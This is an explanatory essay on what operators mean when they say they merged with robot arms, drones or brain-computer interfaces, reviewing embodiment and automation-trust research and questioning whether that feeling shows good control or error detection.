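# When operators say they have merged with their machines: what the reports show about control, trust and oversight

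## What operators mean when they say they merged with a machine

People who work closely with machines sometimes say that the machine became part of them. The machine may be a robot arm, an aircraft on the other side of the world, a slot machine or a program that helps with writing. They say things like "it was my arm", "I was there" or "we acted as one". These statements are reports of merging. Psychologists, engineers and philosophers have each studied some of what lies behind them, often with little contact between the fields. It is far from settled whether a safety engineer should be pleased or worried to hear one.

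*What is it like to use a BCI?* (Kögel, Jox and Friedrich, 2020) reports interviews with nine people who used brain-computer interfaces (BCIs), devices that measure brain activity and turn it into computer output such as a movement command. One of them, called Nicole in the study, described learning to move a robot arm. She recalled that on what she thought was the second day of training, "it became my arm. I felt like it was part of me."

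In *The Distance Paradox* (2019), Peter Lee, who studies the ethics of air warfare at the University of Portsmouth, describes listening to a missile strike over a headset. The crew of a Reaper, an armed drone piloted from the ground, fired at a distant target. In the silence afterwards, Lee noticed that he had stopped breathing, and then that everyone else on the line had too. He was a visitor, not an operator, and he does not claim in that passage that he felt he was at the scene, but his body had reacted to a distant event as if it were close by.

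Another meaning is absorption, which can happen without a robot. Someone playing a game or working on a spreadsheet can lose track of a whole evening without feeling that the keyboard is a limb or that they are somewhere else.

"Merged" will do as a word for all of these, which is the trouble with it. Researchers use narrower terms.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The feeling that a device or limb is part of one's own body | Nicole says "my arm" of a robot arm |
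| Sense of agency | The feeling that one is causing an action and its effects | A crane driver feels that she swung the load |
| Self-location | The feeling of where in space one is | A man in a virtual-reality headset feels that he is inside the virtual body he sees when he looks down |
| Presence | The feeling of being in a remote or simulated place | A woman in a headset backs away from a drop that exists only on the display |
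| Flow | Deep absorption in a task, in which acting and being aware of acting seem to become one | A player looks up from a game and finds the evening gone |
| Over-identification | Treating a machine's abilities, outputs or judgement as one's own to a degree the facts do not support | A clerk boasts of her eye for fraud when software picked out every case |

Ownership, agency and self-location together make up the sense of embodiment. *The Sense of Embodiment in Virtual Reality* (Kilteni, Groten and Slater, 2012) defines it as the sense that arises when a person processes the properties of an outside body as if they were those of her own biological body. Presence is closely related to self-location. *Embodiment, Presence, and Their Intersections* (Nostadt, Abbink and colleagues, 2020), a survey of research on both, follows Kilteni in distinguishing self-location, which concerns being inside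 a body, from presence, which concerns being in a room and doesn't require having a body there. The survey's own working definition is that a person is present when her senses and nervous system respond much as they would in the real situation. Peter Lee's held breath would count as a sign of presence under this definition, but presumably a cinema audience's would too.

Over-identification is the only one of the six entries in the table that is a judgment rather than an experience. *Embodiment and Estrangement* quotes a patient whose implant forecast her epileptic seizures. She said the device "became me" and that with it "I felt like I could do anything". Her words alone don't show whether she over-identified, because if the forecasts were good, much of her new confidence may have been justified.

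### One feeling without another

*Neural Substrates of Body Ownership and Agency during Voluntary Movement* (Abdulkarim, Guterstam and colleagues, 2023) shows that these experiences can occur separately. The experimenters hid the right hand of each of 29 volunteers under a cloth and laid a wooden hand in a grey rubber glove beside it, with its index finger 15 centimetres to the left of the real one. Levers under the table joined the two index fingers so that they rose together. The experimenters could let the volunteer lift the finger or push it up for her. They could also pull out a pin and move the wooden finger separately, about half a second late, and they could turn the wooden hand round by 180 degrees.

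Ownership and agency both require the real and wooden fingers to move together. Ownership also requires the wooden hand to lie as a real hand would, no matter who lifts the finger. Agency requires the volunteer to lift the finger herself, but it persists when the wooden hand is turned backwards. So when the experimenter pushes her finger, the volunteer can feel that the wooden hand is hers and that she is not moving it. When she lifts her own finger and a backwards hand follows, she feels in control of something that is not part of her. Brain scans of the same volunteers showed largely separate activity for the two feelings, with some overlap in the premotor cortex, an area involved in preparing movement.

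*Sliding Perspectives* (Maselli and Slater, 2014) also separated ownership from self-location, using whole virtual bodies. In one of the experiments that Nostadt and colleagues survey, changing the gender of a person's virtual shadow altered ownership but not agency or presence. But two of the surveyed studies found a general link between presence and embodiment, so a person who reports one is somewhat more likely to report the other. All twelve experimental studies in the survey used virtual environments rather than real remote machines.

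For safety, the most important distinction is between ownership and control. *Weakening the subjective sensation of own hand ownership* describes an experiment in which people felt less strongly that their own hand belonged to them, but their rapid finger movements did not suffer. The same paper cites a patient who, after brain damage, felt that their entire body was foreign but apparently planned and carried out movements without difficulty. Similarly, Kilteni and colleagues say that an operator can embody a remote robot through agency alone, while ownership and self-location stay with the operator's own body. A skilled operator can therefore still say "it's just a tool". One example is a BCI user whom Kögel and colleagues call Neil, for whom it "usually just feels like I am, you know, using a tool".

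### How a tool drops out of attention

Why should a machine ever stop feeling like a machine? Practice is part of the answer. A beginner watches the tool, and an expert watches the work. Beneath that lies what neuropsychologists call the body schema, a model of the body that the brain updates from the senses and uses to guide movement, mostly outside awareness. (The body image is different: it consists of what people know and believe about their bodies.)

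The schema changes quickly. *The Embodiment of Objects*, a review, describes people who picked things up with a 40-centimetre mechanical grabber. Afterwards, they reached with their bare hands the way one would expect of someone with a longer arm. When an experimenter touched their elbow and fingertip while they were blindfolded, they pointed to two places further apart than they had before using the grabber. *Body Schema plasticity of the arm* similarly reports that people judged the middle of their arm to be nearer the hand after training with a tool. In monkeys that learned to rake in food, neurons that respond to objects near the hand came to respond over a larger area. *Rewiring the evolution of the human hand* describes this change as a possible basis for taking the tool into the schema.

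People can use a tool without feeling that it is part of their body. Cardinali, Zanini and colleagues (2021), in *The toolish hand illusion*, point out that putting down a fork after dinner does not feel like losing a hand. They tried to make a tool feel like part of the body by brushing a volunteer's hidden finger while she watched a brush stroke a grabber in the same rhythm, a variant of the rubber hand illusion. In the first experiment, with 16 people, the felt position of the finger shifted 1.2 centimetres towards the grabber. In the second, with 40 people, participants agreed more with "I felt as if the tool were part of my body" when the strokes matched than when they did not.

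Cardinali and colleagues call this ownership of a tool, which seems generous. In the second experiment, ownership ratings under matched brushing did not rise above the neutral point of the scale, so the brushing only moved people from disagreeing to being unsure. Using the grabber did not strengthen the effect either. Jahanian Najafabadi, Küster and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of sense of body ownership but not agency*, found that ownership did emerge during training with a virtual tool, and that ownership, but not agency, went along with a changed body schema. It is still unclear how the body schema and the feeling of ownership are related. According to *Tool Embodiment*, some researchers hold that a rubber hand is taken into the body, while a tool only extends it.

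Philosophers arrived at much the same idea by describing experience. In *Being and Time* (1927), Martin Heidegger used the example of a carpenter with a hammer. While the hammering goes well, the carpenter attends to his work and acts through the hammer. If the head comes loose, he stops to look at the hammer and sees it as an object with properties. Maurice Merleau-Ponty made a similar point about a blind man's cane, through which the man feels what it touches without noticing the cane itself.

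Engineers have made that transparency a goal. Pioneers of virtual reality described presence as the "illusion of non-mediation", a phrase that *Neural Mechanisms of Bodily Self-Consciousness and the Experience of Presence* traces to Lombard and Ditton in 1997. Falcone (2020) writes in *Design Challenges to achieve the Sense of Embodiment* that in teleoperation, the control of a machine at a distance, operators who feel strong embodiment are less aware of the remote device as an intermediary. Falcone considers this an advantage, but operators who notice the device less may also inspect it less.

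### Trust, reliance and reliability

Engineers have mostly approached the question of whether people check their machines through trust, usually starting with Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004). Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she is vulnerable to it. Reliance is what she does with the machine or its output. Beliefs shape attitudes and attitudes shape intentions, but circumstances can stop people from acting on their intentions, so trust and reliance can differ. A pilot may trust the autopilot but have no time to engage it. Workload and self-confidence also affect what people do, whatever their level of trust. Reliability is a property of the machine, which Lee and See list under performance, one of three things on which people base their trust. The others are process (how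 the machine works) and purpose (why its designers built it).

Calibrated trust is trust that matches what the machine can do. Over-trust exceeds the machine's abilities and leads to misuse. Lee and See mention the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned and let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Under-trust, which Lee and See call distrust, falls short of the machine's abilities and leads to disuse, as when paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Trust has low resolution if it barely changes when the machine goes from good to poor, and low specificity if it extends to a whole system when only some of its modes deserve it. More recent work, such as *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, applies the same scheme to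 AI agents.

People who are inclined to trust automation do not necessarily trust it too much. Lee and See cite an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation caught 53.4% of automation failures in one condition, while people who scored low caught 18.7%. This is the opposite of what their scores would suggest, and a good reason not to infer vigilance from a questionnaire.

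Merging fits awkwardly into this scheme because trust, as Lee and See define it, requires two parties, a person and an agent that acts on her behalf. People ordinarily use their hands without trusting them in that sense. If a machine has come to feel like a hand, an operator might sincerely say how far she trusts it, but her answer might have little to do with whether she would notice it going wrong.

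### Four questions, two expectations

To judge what a report of merging is evidence of, one has to know what the operator said, what the machine was doing at the time, and who noticed its errors.

The exact words matter because they point to a particular experience, and because people pick up ways of talking from others. Nicole recalled that "they", presumably the people training her, stopped saying "the robotic arm" and that she then began to say "my arm". Her feeling may have been entirely real, but the people around her had shown her how to phrase it.

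A feeling of unity with a machine can outlast the control that produced it. *Cybernic robot hand-arm that realizes cooperative work as a new hand-arm* describes a robot arm for people with one paralysed arm. Users who steered it with electrical signals from that arm rated it 5, the top score, for feeling like part of their body, while a participant who gave it only spoken commands rated it 1. The developers believe that the feeling of oneness persisted when the arm later worked from learned data without those signals. The study had very few participants, and the developers want a larger trial. If they are right, we cannot tell whether an operator was controlling a machine from their report that it felt like part of them.

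Reports of errors reveal more than reports of feelings, provided we ask who noticed the error and whom they blamed. Another BCI user whom Kögel and colleagues interviewed said, "When there was a wrong command, I got cross with myself". *Consent in flux*, a paper on the ethics of these implants, treats such self-blame as a hallmark of embodied agency. Unlike the crew of the *Royal Majesty*, this user noticed that something had gone wrong, but may have missed that the device could be at fault. An operator who always blames her own concentration will try harder instead of calling the engineer.

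With those answers, one can judge what the report supports. It may be good evidence that the operator felt merged with the machine, but no evidence that the operator is skilled or that the machine deserves confidence.

One view is that merging with a machine is a sign of good control. Falcone (2020) asserts that strong embodiment can improve performance in teleoperation. In *Embodiment at Work*, Falcone (2025) also calls embodiment a "structural determinant" of safety at work, but concedes that researchers have seldom linked presence or ownership to precision or to recovery from errors. The evidence is mixed even on performance. In an experiment described by Nostadt and colleagues, operators who felt ownership of a false limb kept a safer distance from obstacles, which made them slower and less accurate.

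The opposite expectation is that merging removes the distance a person needs to doubt the machine. On this view, the transparency that makes a tool pleasant to use also hides its faults, so the operator who feels most at one with it will be the last to suspect a problem.

The two disagree about what happens when the machine errs, and each may be right about a different kind of error. A person's sense of agency depends on a match between the movement she expects and the one she sees, and in Abdulkarim's experiment a lag of half a second was enough to break it. An operator would therefore notice when a robot arm lags or jerks, especially if she had felt the arm as her own. A navigation system that puts the ship in the wrong place, or a forecast that is wrong, gives no such signal.

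## Operators of remote robot arms

A remote robot arm is the simplest machine to merge with, because it makes few decisions. The operator moves her hand, the arm copies the movement somewhere else, and a camera shows her the result. If merging accompanies good control with any machine, it should do so with a remote arm. Engineers who want operators to feel at one with an arm have borrowed much of their method from a psychology experiment with a rubber hand.

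### From a rubber hand to a robot arm

Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen described the rubber hand illusion in 1998, in *Rubber hands 'feel' touch that eyes see*. A volunteer sits with one hand hidden and looks at a rubber hand in front of her. The experimenter strokes both hands with a paintbrush, in the same place and at the same moment, so the touch she sees matches the touch she feels in everything but location. Before long she may feel that the rubber hand is hers, though the illusion fails if the strokes are out of time with each other. If the experimenter asks where her hidden hand is, she tends to place it too close to the rubber one, an error psychologists call proprioceptive drift. Some experimenters also hit the rubber hand with a hammer and watch for signs of fear.

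The usual explanation is that the brain works out where the hand is from sight and the felt position of the limb (proprioception), giving more weight to whichever is more reliable at the time. In poor light, for instance, sight counts for less. The brain should combine the two only if they concern the same hand, and the matching strokes make that seem likely. Wajon (2015), in *Changing behavior during teleoperation by tricking the brain?*, remarks that a lifetime of knowing what one's hand looks like can give way surprisingly easily.

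Matched movement can produce the illusion of owning a fake hand, just as matched touch can. Abdulkarim's wooden hand, for example, rose when the volunteer lifted her own finger. This setup has most of the parts of a teleoperation system. The illusion also occurs when the volunteer sees the hand through a camera and monitor, or in virtual reality. Placing the camera where her eyes would be helps.

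How much the robot arm has to look like a human arm is less clear. Wajon lists a similar appearance among the conditions for the illusion. In *Breathe with Me*, Wald, Maimon and colleagues (2025) point to experiments in which people embodied robot arms that did not look human, and favour the hypothesis that embodiment depends on whether the arm does what the person intends. If they are right, operators could also embody industrial arms that do not look human.

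### Ten volunteers and a hydraulic arm

In *Robust Immersive Bilateral Teleoperation of Beyond-Human-Scale Manipulators with Enhanced Transparency*, Hejrati, Mustalahti and Mattila (2025) tested a remote-control system on a full-size hydraulic arm, the kind used in mining, forestry and construction. The operator wears an arm exoskeleton that sends her movements to the machine and pushes back when the machine meets resistance. A camera on the machine turns with her head and sends its picture to her virtual-reality headset. The system can enlarge her movements up to 13 times and her force up to 1,000 times.

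Nine men and one woman tested the system. They had two or three minutes to get used to the exoskeleton, and then used the hydraulic arm to grasp an object, in one condition with the headset and in another with a monitor. Afterwards they rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The statements, slightly shortened here, are typical of embodiment questionnaires.

| Component | Statement | Headset | Monitor |
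|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | I could control the remote arm as if it was my own | 5.2 | 4.1 |
| Agency | My movements caused the remote arm's movements | 6.5 | 5.8 |
| Agency | The remote arm's movements influenced my own | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Agency (reversed) | The remote arm was moving by itself | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Self-location | I was located where the machine was | 5.4 | 3.1 |
| Self-location | I saw the surroundings through the machine's eyes | 6.0 | 3.6 |
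| Self-location | I looked around with my own head movements | 6.2 | 1.0 |
| Ownership | The remote body was part of my own body | 4.9 | 3.7 |
| Ownership | The remote body was an extension of my own body | 4.9 | 4.3 |

The volunteers agreed most strongly that their movements caused the arm's movements. They rated their sense of owning the arm less than a point above the middle of the scale, although Hejrati and colleagues had not set out to produce that feeling. The ratings are little help in deciding whether operators take a machine into their bodies or only extend their bodies with it. With the headset, the volunteers rated both statements 4.9. With the monitor, they leaned towards "extension", but their answers varied so much that, among ten people, the gap could easily be due to chance.

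Hejrati and colleagues convert the nine ratings to a scale from 0 to 100 and report 76.65 for the headset and 51.11 for the monitor, a relative gain of 50%. Some of that gain is automatic, because operators can't look around by moving their heads when they use a fixed monitor. The statement about doing so therefore scored 1.0 for the monitor, the lowest possible rating. Without that statement, the two scores would be about 75 and 58, and the gain would be 31%, which is still large for a change of display.

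The volunteers also rated how confident they felt using the system, and their ratings rose from 4.7 with the monitor to 6.1 with the headset. They were faster with the headset too, taking 25 seconds on average to complete the task, compared with 45 with the monitor. It is unclear whether their confidence was justified after a few minutes' practice, because the arm worked properly throughout and they never had to deal with a fault.

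### Does the feeling make a better operator?

A camera that turns with the head gives operators a better view, which would speed them up even if they felt no embodiment. So the volunteers' faster work doesn't show that the feeling helped them. To credit the feeling, we would want evidence that people who feel it more also perform better with the same equipment.

*Sense of Embodiment Supports Motor Learning and Adaptation in Tele-Robotics* (Falcone, Lieftink and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments. In one, 28 people put a peg into two holes as many times as they could in 90 seconds. They did this three times with their own hand and three times with a robot hand, always watching through a headset. For 15 of them, the camera showed the scene from their own viewpoint, and the glove that controlled the robot signalled touch when they gripped or released the peg. For the other 13, the camera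 faced them, so they saw everything mirrored, and the touch signal lasted as long as they held the peg.

With the robot hand, the natural-view group placed the peg an average of 2.62 times per trial, compared with 0.36 for the mirrored group. The natural-view group also reported more ownership (3.99 against 2.74 out of 7) and agency (3.69 against 3.06), while self-location hardly differed. The natural-view group improved from trial to trial, but the mirrored group's improvement was not statistically significant. Falcone and colleagues conclude that embodiment speeds up learning.

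The data do not fully support that conclusion. A mirrored view makes almost anyone clumsy, whatever they feel about the robot, and people who place a peg once in three trials have few successes to learn from. A statistically significant improvement in one group but not in another also does not prove that the groups learned at different rates. Most importantly, within each group, the people who felt more embodied in the robot hand did not place more pegs.

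In the other experiment, thirty people used an industrial robot arm to press whichever button lit up. They worked in three groups of ten, with a one-way signal delay of 0, 10 or 20 milliseconds. Each person tried two control programs, an established design and one that predicted the operator's movement to make up for the delay. When there was a delay, people scored better on the task and gave higher embodiment ratings with the predictive program. Without a delay, performance did not differ significantly between the programs. Again, people with higher embodiment ratings did not press more buttons in any of the groups. Good equipment therefore seems to raise both the feeling of embodiment and performance, with the feeling itself contributing little to performance.

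However, an earlier study of 28 people, cited in *Embodiment-aware control by inference over the operator* (Falcone, 2026), found that performance correlated with ownership (0.36) and agency (0.42). Correlations of that size would account for about 13% and 18% of the differences in performance between people. With samples this small, a real but modest link could easily show up in one study and not in the next.

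Speed and accuracy also do not always improve together. In *MESSPa*, Vimolmongkolporn, Gourmelen and colleagues (2026) studied a small robot arm that a person can wear on the shoulder or take off and leave elsewhere. They built a shoulder pad that makes the arm copy the wearer's upper-body movements. Four balloons in the pad press on the shoulder to show which quarter of its workspace the arm is in. Thirteen people used the pad to aim a laser pointer at targets, and the researchers compared them with 12 people from their previous study who had steered with a keyboard.

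Detaching the arm from the shoulder slowed the keyboard users by 2.1 seconds per target and the pad users by only 0.6. With the arm detached, the pad users reported more agency than the keyboard users but no more ownership. Despite feeling more in control, they were less accurate, by a few millimetres at most, when pointing was their only task. The difference was not significant when both groups also had to call out colours while pointing. Vimolmongkolporn and colleagues suggest that the balloons may have distracted people from fine positioning.

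Wajon's experiment is harder to interpret. Sixteen men steered a remote tool towards targets and around obstacles. The tool was sometimes a 3D-printed hand and sometimes a printed object of similar shape, which Wajon had designed not to produce the illusion of ownership. The men kept further from the obstacles with the object than with the hand. Nostadt and colleagues describe an experiment with the opposite result, in which ownership made operators more cautious. Wajon doesn't claim that the illusion explains the difference between the tools, because the men's questionnaire answers indicated it with both.

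Engineers have traditionally aimed for fidelity rather than for a feeling in the operator. They call a teleoperation system transparent when it transmits motion and force unchanged. More transparency isn't always better. Falcone cites van der Walt and colleagues (2025), who found that reproducing the mass and friction of the remote surroundings made operators slower and made them use more force. This makes sense, since an operator who feels the full weight of a load also has to push it. She may need only as much force feedback as she can perceive and use.

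### Did they feel it, or expect to feel it?

All of these ratings depend on people reporting what they felt and not what they thought they should feel. An experiment by Wald and colleagues shows how hard that is to guarantee. Twenty-six people steered a small robot arm with a game controller while the arm also rose and fell slightly, following either their own breathing or recordings of other people's. When the arm followed their own breathing, ownership ratings rose from 2.12 to 2.59 on one seven-point scale and from 1.80 to 2.16 on another. Agency ratings did not change significantly.

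Even the higher ratings are on the "disagree" side of the scale, so hardly anyone can have thought the arm was theirs. A bigger problem is that the experimenters had told participants beforehand that the arm might or might not respond to their breathing. Everyone went through both conditions, and 20 of the 26 said they noticed the arm responding. These cues, which psychologists call demand characteristics, could let participants guess what the study was about and which answer the experimenters hoped for.

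Lush and colleagues (2020) raise this objection to reports of embodiment in general. A participant may give the answer she thinks the experimenter wants without feeling anything. If she is suggestible, she may instead come to feel what she thinks is expected. Her report is then honest, but it is better evidence of her suggestibility than of anything the robot did.

A general readiness to agree should raise the ratings whether or not the strokes or breaths match, so a difference between the conditions ought to be real if participants expect the same thing in both. In the breathing experiment they presumably didn't. Which ratings rose is better evidence that participants weren't just agreeing. A wish to please would probably have raised both ownership and agency, but Wald's participants reported only more ownership and Vimolmongkolporn's only more agency.

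Psychologists can also measure things that are harder to fake than a rating. Besides proprioceptive drift, they record how much a person sweats when something threatens the false limb, and how wide her pupils are. These measures don't always agree with people's ratings. In a study by Falcone and Taylor (2024), synchrony between seen and felt movement changed ownership ratings and performance but barely affected the proprioceptive measures. The ratings are probably good enough for comparing two control systems across a group of people, but a single rating from one operator is much weaker evidence.

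Falcone proposes estimating embodiment continuously while the operator works, instead of relying on questionnaires afterwards. The estimate would use measurements of the operator's pupils, three measures of her gaze (such as how far it runs ahead of her hand), and whether the task is succeeding. The same program would estimate whether she relies more on sight or on proprioception. Every five seconds, it could then adjust the strength of the feedback and tailor it to one of those two senses.

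The model behind this is simple enough to write down. Embodiment has three levels, and each second the operator may move up one with probability

0.25 × exp(−*d*²/0.5) × *k*

where *d* is the distance between her reliance on sight or proprioception and the current setting, and *k* is the strength of the feedback, with a maximum of 1. Take an operator who relies entirely on sight. At full strength, a compromise setting (*d* = 1) gives her a 3% chance per second of moving up, and the right setting (*d* = 0) gives her 25%.

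In a simulation with 300 artificial operators, this raised average embodiment, on a scale from 0 to 2, from 0.73 with the best fixed setting to 1.68. The operators were software, and Falcone had built them on much the same assumptions as the controller, so the size of the gain means little for real people. Nearly all of the benefit disappeared when the gaze signal that the program relied on most carried no information. Another version was designed only to keep the pupils small, as a sign that nothing had surprised the operator. It spent 19% of the time on the weakest feedback, which gives an operator less to be surprised by but also less information to steer with. Task success fell to 74%, against 90% for the full controller.

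Falcone says that studies with people must come first, and must find signals of embodiment that don't depend on effort. That will be difficult, since pupils also widen when a task is hard. Even a perfect live measure would measure only the feeling. If it rose during a shift, a supervisor would know that the operator felt more at one with the arm, but would have to check separately whether the arm was doing the right thing.

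### What experts trust

In *Elicitation of trustworthiness requirements for highly dexterous teleoperation systems with signal latency*, Louca, Vrublevskis and colleagues (2023) interviewed 13 people who operate remote arms for a living. Four worked on nuclear reactors, three under water and three in bomb disposal, and three were surgeons who operate with robots. The interviewer asked whether they were confident that the machine would perform as intended, and why. None of the six main questions was about whether the arm felt like part of the body.

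Delay was one of the main subjects, because it means operators see the result of a command late. One bomb-disposal operator described opening a car door with a robot. As the door swings, the gripper can slip, and the operator has less than a second to correct it. Over a wireless link with a delay of one or two seconds, he sees the slip too late. The team taped and zip-tied a crowbar to the robot so that it could hook the door.

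How much delay people tolerate depends on how serious a mistake would be. The surgeons and the reactor operators noticed no delay in their normal work and insisted on near-immediate control. Some said they would refuse to use a system with a lag. A surgeon has to respond to bleeding within seconds. Louca and colleagues mention an operation between Strasbourg and New York with an average delay of 155 milliseconds, at a time when surgeons put the safe limit at 330 milliseconds. On Hejrati's hydraulic arm, a fixed delay of 150 milliseconds raised the typical position error during contact from 2.7 to 10 centimetres.

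Underwater operators can work more slowly. One reported that a fault had given his team's system a varying delay of about two seconds. With experience they adapted, and went on replacing components and joining connectors. Nobody measured the team's sense of agency, but their delay was about four times the one at which Abdulkarim's volunteers lost theirs, so the arm probably didn't feel like their own. If so, they did skilled work without that feeling. Reactor operators said they would cope with such a delay by making a small movement, waiting for the picture, and then making another. At delays of a minute, operators stop steering and send general instructions, which is closer to how people run a Mars rover.

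To find out what makes a system trustworthy, Louca and colleagues scored each feature raised in the interviews. A feature got 3 points from each interviewee who treated it as a "must have", 2 for "should", 1 for "could", and minus 3 if the interviewee did not want it. They divided the total by the number of interviewees. The highest-scoring feature was operators understanding the system's capabilities and limits as an engineer would (2.54). Testing in stages, from software to a mock-up to the real job, came second (1.85), followed by several camera views and warnings that explain the cause of a fault (both 1.77). Many hours of practice on a machine that rarely goes wrong scored 1.54.

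Several things that laboratories use to produce embodiment ranked near the bottom. Virtual-reality headsets scored minus 0.46, though that reflects just two people who rejected them. Touch and force feedback in systems with a delay scored zero because opinions cancelled out, but the reactor operators, who have no delay, depend heavily on force feedback. The experts also wanted a fixed camera that shows the whole machine from outside. A view from the robot's position may feel more natural, but it leaves out most of the robot. In Falcone and colleagues' peg experiment, an outside view was part of the setup used to suppress embodiment, although that view was mirrored and nobody would choose to work with it.

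Unlike the rest, the surgeons wanted to know what their robots can and can't do but left the engineering to others. All three considered safety checks by a reputable authority essential, and two described having the manufacturer's experts on hand to deal with problems. One of them wanted those experts to be able to compare "what it thinks it's doing vs. what it's actually doing". So in an operating theatre, someone other than the surgeon at the controls may be the one who notices a fault in the robot.

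Embodiment questionnaires leave out that comparison. A high score is reasonable evidence that the arm followed the operator's movements closely and with little lag, and that the viewpoint suited her. But none of these experimenters made an arm malfunction and counted how many operators noticed. In both Hejrati's and Vimolmongkolporn's questionnaires, agreeing that the arm "was moving by itself" counts as a sign of weak agency, so if an arm did drift, an operator who noticed would score lower than one who didn't.

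The operator would not feel some faults. Hejrati's machine has no force sensors, so software estimates the force of contact and the exoskeleton presses on the operator's arm accordingly. When the system multiplied the operator's force by 1,000, the force at the far end differed from the intended force by as much as 849 newtons, about the weight of a grown man. Scaled down by the same factor, that error is 0.85 newtons at the operator's end, less than the weight of an apple. An operator could feel entirely at one with the arm and miss the error, while someone watching a gauge on the machine would have a better chance of noticing it.

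## A brain-controlled robot arm that its user called her own

When the operator of a remote arm moves her hand, the system can measure where the hand went. A paralysed person who steers an arm with a brain-computer interface gives the system no movement to measure, so software has to estimate the movement she intends from her brain activity. The estimate can be wrong even when she has done everything right. When she sees the arm go the wrong way, she often can't tell whether her concentration or the equipment was at fault.

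### How brain activity becomes movement

*Embodiment Is Related to Better Performance on a Brain–Computer Interface* (Juliano, Spicer and colleagues, 2020) describes a simple system. Electrodes on the scalp record electrical activity over the left motor cortex, which controls the right side of the body. A program measures the strength of rhythms between 8 and 24 hertz, which weaken when a person moves or imagines moving, and compares it with a recording of that person at rest. Once a second, the program moves a virtual wrist one step towards a target if the rhythms are weaker than at rest, or one step back if they are stronger.

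The user controls a single quantity here, and the program determines everything else about the movement, including which joint moves. The wrist would also advance if the rhythms weakened for a reason unrelated to wrists.

Electrodes implanted in the motor cortex give a much richer signal. *Assistive Technologies for Individuals with a Disability from a Neurological Condition*, a 2025 review, describes a patient with paralysed arms and legs who trained for 13 weeks with an artificial arm. By the end, the patient could control its position in three dimensions, its orientation in three more, and its grip. The user attempts a preset series of movements so that the decoder, the program that turns brain activity into commands, can learn which patterns go with which movements. The signals change over time, so the decoder gets worse until someone recalibrates it.

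Some BCIs decode attention rather than movement. In a P300 system, letters or icons light up on a screen, and the software uses the P300, a brain response to a stimulus that stands out, to work out which one the user is attending to. Using it is more like choosing from a menu than moving a limb.

### Nine users

*What is it like to use a BCI?*, the study in which Nicole and Neil appear, covers all of these kinds of device. Kögel, Jox and Friedrich sought people with physical impairments who had operated a BCI for medical research, which ruled out devices that only monitor the brain. Patient organisations were little help, so they recruited through research teams and users they had already interviewed. The nine participants were aged 24 to 77. Six came from Germany, two from the United States and one from France. Some answered in writing because they had difficulty speaking.

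The researchers analysed the answers using grounded theory, which means they broke the transcripts down into small ideas and built categories from them instead of testing a hypothesis. The names are pseudonyms.

| User | Device | What it was for | Sessions | What the user said about errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nicole | Implant | Robot arm | Over 100 | Usually a problem with the training, hardware or software |
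| Neil | Implant | Robot arm | Over 50 | Poor programming, worn or overheated robots, sometimes his own tiredness |
| Walter | Scalp cap (P300) | Email and painting programs | 3 | His own concentration |
| Wolfgang | Scalp cap (P300) | Email and painting programs | 3 | His own concentration, but also noise, poor measurement or too little time |
| Karl | Scalp cap (P300) | Email and painting programs | About 20 | Felt responsible for what he did on purpose, less so for system errors |
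| Robert | Scalp cap (imagined movement) | Exoskeleton training | Over 50 | Worrying about one error caused the next |
| Rudi | Scalp cap (imagined movement) | Racing game | Over 50 | Distraction and strong feelings |
| Mrs Edlinger | Scalp cap (P300) | Painting program at home | Over 100 | Not quoted on errors |
| Stefan | Near-infrared light | Test session, which failed | 1 | Not quoted on errors |

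Nicole and Neil both had electrodes on the primary motor cortex and both steered a robot arm, yet Nicole came to call it her arm while Neil usually felt that he was using a tool. Long practice doesn't explain the difference, since Nicole dated her feeling to about the second day. Mrs Edlinger has had long practice, painting with her BCI at home and exhibiting the pictures, but she thinks of it as a colleague and "friendly helper" and says that it has not changed who she is. Robert took six or seven months to feel connected to an on-screen figure that represented him, and even then he understood that the machine was outside him.

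Nicole didn't speak of the arm in only one way, either. She also said, "I can make a machine do it."

### Who gets the blame

The users noticed errors by comparing what the device did with what they had meant it to do. Walter, for example, judged his success by whether the screen showed what he had commanded. This comparison is enough to catch a wrong letter, but it doesn't show what caused the error.

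Walter "got cross with" himself over wrong commands because he had apparently not concentrated. Wolfgang, too, was annoyed that he might have focused too little. He explained that the computer doesn't make these mistakes on purpose and "just can't help it", so "it is on me". This reasoning is nearly the opposite of merging with the machine. Wolfgang held himself responsible because he saw the computer as an obedient tool that can't be blamed.

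This self-blame may also be partly correct. P300 systems depend on attention, and users of several kinds of BCI said noise or bad news had spoiled sessions. Rudi said he had to be "dead inside" for the training to work. Robert found that if he wondered why a command had failed, the next one failed too. A user who blames himself for the decoder's mistake may therefore get upset and cause the next error himself.

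Nicole said that when something went wrong, the technical team more often than not had to find the problem on their side, because "my brain was doing what it was supposed to do". Neil admitted that the system worked less well when he had slept badly, but he also thought computers were sometimes "dumb" at reading brains.

These answers are a problem for the idea that self-blame is a sign of embodiment. *Consent in flux*, the 2026 paper that calls it a hallmark of embodied agency, quotes Nicole on her arm and then, in the next paragraph, an unnamed participant who got cross with himself. That participant is Walter, who had worn a removable cap for three sessions to pick items in email and painting programs, though a reader could easily assume he had an implant like Nicole's. Kögel and colleagues quote neither Walter nor Wolfgang as saying that the system felt like part of him. Nicole, who did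 say so, blamed the equipment. Neil also blamed it, without any feeling of merging.

*Consent in flux* compares blaming oneself for a device's errors to the way people relate to their bodies when their bodies fail them. The comparison doesn't help much, because people can regard something as part of themselves and still blame it when it goes wrong, as a runner with a cramp usually blames her calf.

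The mistake could have practical consequences. The paper is about long-term implants, and it argues that a patient who agreed before surgery to have the device removed later should be asked again if it has become part of how she acts. That argument doesn't need the claim about blame, because it also rests on what patients say about their devices and how much they depend on them. But a hospital that treated self-blame as evidence would conclude that Walter had incorporated his device, even though his cap came off at the end of each session, and would miss that Nicole had incorporated hers.

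Experience is a more likely explanation for what each user blamed. Nicole and Neil had worked alongside engineers for dozens of sessions and seen them track down faults. Walter and Wolfgang had done only three sessions, so they had less reason to suspect the software. Nicole had also come to regard her brain as the most important part of her, a change that Kögel and colleagues call "brainification". If she identified most with her brain, and it had worked correctly, she could call the arm hers without taking the blame for its errors.

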